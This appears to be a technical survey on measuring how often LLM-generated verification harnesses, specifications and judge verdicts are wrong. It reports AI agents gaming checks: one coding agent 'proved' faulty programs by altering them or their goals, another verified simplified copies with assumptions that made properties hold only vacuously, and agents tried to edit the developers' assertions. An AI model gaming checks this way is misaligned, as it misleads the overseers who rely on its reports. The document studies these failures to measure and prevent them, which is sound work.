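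Contracts can be worth these complications when unrolling takes too long. On code from ML-KEM, an encryption standard whose polynomials have 256 coefficients, ESBMC did not finish within 600 seconds when it fully unrolled the loops, and CBMC took 599.7 seconds. With contracts, ESBMC took 104.8 seconds and CBMC took 239.9. These loops always make 256 passes, so with full unrolling the unwinding assertions can pass, and the result then no longer holds only up to a chosen depth. Contracts were sometimes slower for functions that are quick to check or that the program calls only once.

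### Checking assumptions while the program runs

The rule requires R ⊆ A, so another way to satisfy it is to make R smaller. A run-time check does this by stopping the real program before it breaks an assumption:

```c
size_t n = get_record_count();
if (n > 10) abort();
```

After this line, `n` is at most 10 in every real execution, whatever `get_record_count` does. Even if a model had wrongly assumed `r < 10`, stopping the program whenever `n` was 10 or more would prevent the faulty loop from overflowing the buffer. But the program would also stop when given ten records, which it is supposed to handle, and in some devices a sudden stop could be as harmful as the original defect.

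The programming language Ada has a command for stating assumptions. Sourceware's *Pragma Assume* recommends it for facts about the outside world that nobody can prove from the program, such as an integer type having at least 64 bits. Depending on a setting, the running program either checks the assumption or ignores it, in which case the assumption is only documentation.

Other assumptions are hard to check this way. A standard C program cannot determine how many readable bytes follow a pointer, and checking that a function left all other memory unchanged would be very slow.

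Tests can provide some evidence instead. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* describes a tool that generates tests from Dafny programs and checks postconditions as the compiled code runs. These include the postconditions of external libraries, which Dafny can't verify. A failed test shows that an assumed postcondition is wrong. Passing tests cover only the inputs they tried, so the assumption could still be wrong for other inputs.

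### Running a verifier without the model's help

If a verifier passes the code without using the language model's contracts and settings, that result doesn't depend on anything the model wrote. If it instead finds a real violation that it missed when using them, something the model wrote is probably wrong.

Sun and colleagues compared BMC-Agent with three unaided verifiers on two sets of programs. The first has 20 safe programs and 7 with errors, all based on an Amazon library. The second is the set of 29 faulty Linux drivers mentioned earlier.

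| Tool | Library: false alarms | Library: no answer | Drivers: errors found | Drivers: wrongly called safe | Drivers: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC-Agent with CBMC | 0 | 2 of 27 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| CBMC | 0 | 2 of 27 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| ESBMC | 3 | 6 of 27 | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| CPAchecker | 1 | 17 of 27 | 13 | 0 | 16 |

On the library, CBMC did as well alone as with BMC-Agent, and both gave no answer for the same two programs, so a run without the agent is clearly worth having there. Such a run is less useful on the drivers, where CBMC alone gave no answer for 19 of 29. Even so, ESBMC and CPAchecker each found some errors there that BMC-Agent missed.

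ESBMC passed one faulty driver as safe, so it would be risky to accept code just because one tool passes it. When two tools disagree, it is safer to withhold the pass until someone has explained why. If the tools share a harness, a wrong assumption in it can make all their results wrong.

### The cost of being conservative

Conservative stubs are often too weak to be useful. A contract with no postcondition gives the caller's proof no facts about the result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that 68 of the 197 contracts in an ML-KEM library had no postcondition, mainly because the library's engineers wanted to prove memory safety. In one of the researchers' own benchmarks, a missing postcondition made the caller's property impossible to prove.

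Even a reasonable postcondition can be too weak. For a memory allocator in FreeRTOS, specifying only that the next free position moves forward was not enough to prove that two allocations never overlap. The researchers had to specify exactly how far it moves. To test what happens when memory runs out, they also had to assume that the first allocation succeeds, because the stub could fail immediately. This assumption is legitimate because it selects the case under test, but the result covers only that case.

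False alarms create the strongest pressure to add assumptions. Before AutoSOUP infers any preconditions, an average of about 167 safety properties fail per harness, even though its stubs already exclude null pointers. Few engineers would investigate that many failures for one function. After the last stage, an average of 531.6 of 539 properties pass, but inferring and comparing the preconditions takes 141.5 minutes per harness, more than three times as long as the two earlier stages together.

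Users can also suppress a warning without changing the model. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, a guide to a verifier for Ada, explains that users may suppress or justify messages because some are false alarms. A justification is useful if a reviewer can check it, but a wrong one has the same effect as a false assumption.

One way to limit this pressure is to publish the final result together with the result of the most conservative run that finishes. AutoSOUP's averages before and after its last stage suggest that roughly 120 of the passing properties in a harness depend on the preconditions added in that stage. A reviewer with limited time can start with those preconditions.

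## Measuring how often accepted outputs are wrong

Most developers of these systems publish a success rate, such as the share of harnesses that compile or the share of programs that verify. A false pass counts as a success in these rates. *HarnessLLM*, for example, reports a 100% success rate for 294 generated harnesses, but this means only that they are syntactically correct. The harnesses are useful, since they exposed six real memory-safety bugs in nine Rust libraries, but that count doesn't show how many bugs they missed.

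In the worst case, a success rate contains no information about correctness. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, collected 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones, each with an assertion about what it should return. A coding agent working freely with a verifier "proved" 98% of each group, so half of its proofs were wrong about the original program. The agent had to translate each program for the verifier and could change the program or its goal in doing so.

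Lahiri's own method separates translation from proof and hides the goal from the model during translation. It also never treats a failed proof as evidence of a bug. In one example, a function should add 1 to every number in a list and return the average, but it adds 1 only once, to the total. To report this bug, the method has to prove that the function returns 1/2 instead of 1 for the list [0, 0]. With Dafny, the method reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of its verdicts were right. A language model that judged every program without a verifier was right 72% of the time.

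These percentages depend on the mix of correct and faulty programs. Lahiri's method proved about 72 of the correct programs and, going by its 94% precision, about five of the faulty ones. At the same rates, fewer than 1% of the proofs would be wrong if one program in ten were faulty, and more than a third would be wrong if nine in ten were. The miss rate, which is the share of faulty programs that pass, is about 5% in both cases. Most users care more about the share of passes that are wrong, but calculating it requires knowing or estimating how many of the programs were faulty.

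### Putting known defects back

One way to measure a miss rate is to put known defects back into a program and see whether verification finds them. Amusuo and colleagues tested AutoSOUP this way on Zephyr, RIOT and Contiki-NG. For each system, they took the first 20 suitable vulnerabilities from a public database and reversed the fixes. The 60 vulnerabilities affect 57 functions. The evaluation also included another 100 randomly selected functions and 20 from FreeRTOS that already had expert harnesses, for a total of 177 entry points (the functions where verification starts).

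AutoSOUP used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The researchers compared it with Seeker, an existing memory-safety verifier, and with a plain coding agent, Codex, whose prompt explained what a good harness should achieve but not how to choose bounds or assumptions. AutoSOUP found 40 of the 60 vulnerabilities, Seeker 25 and the plain agent 17. A harness counted as valid if it compiled and verified the intended function. On the 57 vulnerable functions, 93% of AutoSOUP's harnesses were valid, compared with 31.6% of the plain agent's. The plain agent often failed to compile the real function and wrote a simpler copy to verify instead.

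| Outcome | AutoSOUP | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 40 | 17 |
| Harness did not compile | 3 | 6 |
| Harness structurally invalid | 0 | 2 |
| Verification ran out of time or memory | 1 | 17 |
| Inaccurate environment model | 2 | 14 |
| Relevant code left out | 3 | 2 |
| Loop bound too small | 1 | 0 |
| CBMC could not detect this defect | 4 | 1 |
| Surrounding program prevents the violation | 6 | 1 |

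A missed vulnerability is more dangerous when the run finishes without reporting it than when the harness fails to compile or the run times out, because the user can see those failures. Not counting vulnerabilities that the surrounding program prevents, AutoSOUP missed 10 of the 50 for which it produced a usable result (20%). The plain agent missed 17 of 34 (50%), mostly because its assumptions excluded the dangerous inputs.

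Seeker's misses can't be broken down this way, because it produces neither a harness nor a coverage report. Besides the timeouts, it stopped with an error on 12 of the 57 functions. Its score of 25 may be too high, since Amusuo and colleagues counted any violation it reported on the vulnerable line, whereas for AutoSOUP they also considered whether the real callers could break the precondition it had inferred.

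A wider AutoSOUP configuration, which also analyzes adjacent source files, found 39 vulnerabilities. It missed none because of left-out code, but it missed more than the narrower configuration did because loop bounds were too small or resources ran out. The narrower configuration took about 130 minutes and cost about $3 per harness, compared with 10 minutes and $0.80 for the plain agent.

AutoSOUP was tested on only 60 vulnerabilities, so the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is wide, from about 54% to 77%. In the study described earlier, harnesses written by people originally found 66 of 89 reintroduced defects (74%), but that study used different defects and a different procedure.

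### More verified properties from worse harnesses

Several of the usual measures of success would have ranked the plain agent above AutoSOUP. The agent finished generating a harness in 98.2% of its attempts and AutoSOUP in 93%. The agent's valid harnesses also had more verified properties:

| Average for valid harnesses | AutoSOUP | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code in the component | 126.1 | 132.5 |
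| Lines that the analysis reached | 108.8 | 57.8 |
| Safety properties | 382.4 | 468.3 |
| Properties reported as verified | 369.5 | 465.1 |
| Share reported as verified | 96.6% | 99.3% |

Properties in code that the analysis never reached still count as verified, because the analysis finds no execution that violates them. The agent's restrictive assumptions kept the analysis out of more than half of the code, so many of its 465 "verified" properties held only vacuously. A fairer comparison would count only the properties in code that the analysis reached. The averages also leave out failed attempts, so they cover different functions for each tool.

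### Newer models

How often AutoSOUP completes a harness depends heavily on the model. On 37 functions from RIOT and Contiki-NG, it completed one for 78.4% with the open-weight model GLM-5 and for 48.6% with MiniMax M2.5.

Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, on three historical bugs in curl and libuv, two widely used C projects. In each case, an assertion the developers had written could fail. The agent wrote the harness, and one automatic check tested whether each stub allowed everything the real function could do. Another check, for false alarms, prevented 11 wrong reports. CBMC found all three bugs. On the corrected code, it proved one case safe and gave no answer for the other two.

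The check on stubs is encouraging because it targets the plain agent's most common silent mistake, but three cases are too few to estimate a miss rate. The agents also tried to modify the developers' assertions, which the system prohibits.

### When planted defects misrepresent natural ones

Known vulnerabilities may be easier to detect than ones nobody has noticed. Amusuo and colleagues also needed an advisory with details of where the error occurs, which favors well-understood defects. The fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

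Reversing an old fix doesn't always bring back a working vulnerability. In the six AutoSOUP cases in the last row of the outcome table, the surrounding code or the default settings ruled out the dangerous input. Counting these cases as ordinary misses makes AutoSOUP look worse than it was.

Lahiri kept a faulty program only if its assertion failed on at least one test input, so his collection has no faulty programs that pass because the assertion is too weak. His results measure errors in translation and in the assumptions about inputs and libraries, but they don't measure weak specifications, which are a common and important type of error.

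Planted defects also lose their value as a measurement once a system has used them to improve its output. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) describes a tool that inserts artificial faults into hardware designs and has a model revise its assertions when they miss one. This is a sensible way to strengthen assertions, but the final detection rate is probably higher than it would be for faults the model hasn't worked on. Measuring the rate for those faults requires a separate set that the model never sees.

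### Auditing a random sample

Without a set of known defects, one can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of accepted outputs by hand. Suppose a sample of 100 contains no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 4.8% for p = 3%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is therefore about 3%.

For a clean sample of n outputs, the limit is the value of p for which

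(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n this is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 outputs without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The exact equation is better for very small samples. Even if the three bugs in the GPT-6 Luna test had been a random sample, finding all of them would still allow a miss rate of up to 63%.

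If the sample does contain errors, the true error rate may still be well above or below the measured one. The expert who reviewed 70 accepted Lean translations for Zhang and colleagues found three errors, or 4.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5% to 11.9%. In another audit, three reviewers who did not know the judges' verdicts found two errors in 46 accepted translations by Aristotle. The rate is also 4.3%, but the interval extends to 14.5% because the sample is smaller.

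These calculations assume that the auditor recognizes every error. One translation was supposed to state that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the Lean hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity. The three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In two other cases, the majority called a translation faithful, but a later review with Lean confirmed that it was wrong.

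The upper limit on the error rate is higher when auditors miss some errors. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified 47 of the 57 translations that people had judged unfaithful, or 82.5%. If an auditor with that detection rate finds no errors in 100 outputs, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6%.

The sample must also come from the accepted outputs. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, Zhang and colleagues reviewed only the rejected translations, so their review doesn't show how often the judge was wrong to accept a translation.

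### The arithmetic of a judge

Hand audits are slow, so many systems have a language model judge each output instead. Suppose a share e of the outputs is wrong, the judge accepts a share m of the wrong ones, and it rejects a share f of the right ones. Then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)(1 − f))

If e = 20%, m = 25.7% and f = 10%, the judge would accept about 51 of the 200 wrong specifications in a set of 1,000 and 720 of the 800 right ones, so 6.7% of the accepted specifications would be wrong. The value of m is the judge's measured miss rate in the Verus-SpecGym test described earlier, while e and f are assumed.

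Now add a second judge, assumed to have the same miss and rejection rates, and accept only what both judges accept:

| Judges | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones accepted | Share of accepted that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 20% |
| One | 51 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 6.7% |
| Two, with independent errors | 13 of 200 | 648 of 800 | 2.0% |
| Two that make the same mistakes | 51 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 6.7% |

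In the actual Verus-SpecGym data from Agarwal and colleagues, the result for one judge was worse. Of the specifications it accepted, 13.6% were wrong, although it rejected 7.7% of the correct ones, slightly better than the assumed 10%. The main difference is that 36% of the specifications were wrong to start with.

A judge with known error rates can also be used to estimate e. The judge rejects a share R = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f of all outputs, which gives

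e = (R − f) / (1 − m − f)

If the same judge rejected 20% of a new batch, about 18% of the whole batch would be wrong, and about 6% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. These estimates hold only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new batch, and those rates can easily change when a different model writes the outputs.

The share of rejections that are justified also depends on how many outputs are wrong. Zhang and colleagues calculate it for a judge that accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones. If 30% of the outputs are wrong, 79% of the rejections are justified, but if only 1% are wrong, just 8% of the rejections are justified. For a very good translator, the judge's rejection rate therefore mostly measures the judge's own mistakes.

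### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, so adding a second judge usually helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models on a 71-model leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

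This distorts judging, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as correct. Judges in the study overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking right answers wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the number is

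k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.39 when judging whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6, the reciprocal of the correlation. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The reference answers were majority votes among 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

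Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and open-weight models, at about 0.07, but adding weaker judges still didn't improve the final decisions on this test. A majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 models.

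With a correlation of 0.56 between two judges, the chance that both accept a wrong specification becomes m² + ρm(1 − m), or 17.3%. The chance that both accept a right one rises from 81% to 86%. About 4.8% of the accepted specifications would then be wrong, compared with 2.0% for independent judges. This assumes that the correlation also applies to specifications, and equally to right and wrong ones, which none of these studies tested.

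Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge Lean translations. Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Gemini-2.5-Pro also accepted 1,309 (98.7%), so requiring both judges to accept removed only 17. This suggests that the second judge added little, but it doesn't prove that the two models share errors, because most of the translations were probably right. A different kind of check, such as testing the specification against known answers, is more likely than a second judge to catch errors that the first one missed.

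### Agreement between samples

Another warning sign is disagreement between several answers from the same model. For example, the sentence "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed" could mean that math students have to work hard too, or that only physics students do. If a model formalizes it several times and the versions differ, someone should reread the sentence.

In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by having each of five models translate every reasoning question five times into input for the solver Z3. They measured how often the solver's answers agreed and how much the translations varied in structure. They scored each of these signals by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1.

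| Model and questions | Variation in structure | Agreement of solver answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, logic puzzles | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, logic puzzles | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| o3-mini, general knowledge | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-v3, general knowledge | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The score of 0.93 rests on only a handful of errors, because o3-mini answered about 94% of the logic puzzles correctly and the test used only 100 samples. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the same signal was barely better than guessing. Agreement between answers was a more consistent signal across the four cases, although never a very strong one. Combining the signals and skipping the most doubtful questions reduced the error rate by 14% to 100%. These models are now old, and anyone using the method with a newer one would have to measure the signals again.

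Comparing a model's outputs can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Agarwal and colleagues had gpt5.3-codex write three specifications for each of the 581 programming problems. All three specifications passed every test for 202 problems, and at least one did for 439. For the 237 problems with mixed results, comparing the specifications could have revealed an error. All three failed for the remaining 142, and where they share the same misunderstanding, they may agree perfectly.
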